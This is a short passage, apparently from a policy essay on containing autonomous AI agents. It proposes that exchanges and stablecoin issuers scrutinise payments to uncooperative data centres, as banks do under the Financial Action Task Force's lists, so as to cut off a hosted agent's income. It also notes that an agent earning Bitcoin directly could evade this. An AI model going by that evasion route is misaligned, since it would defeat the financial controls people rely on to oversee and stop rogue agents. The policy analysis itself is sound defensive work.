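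A gentler precedent comes from banking, where the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks elsewhere examine payments to and from them more closely. Exchanges and stablecoin issuers could do the same with payments to uncooperative data centres. They could still cut off the income of an agent using such a host if it depended on clients who pay in dollars, but probably not if the agent could earn Bitcoin directly and the host accepted it.
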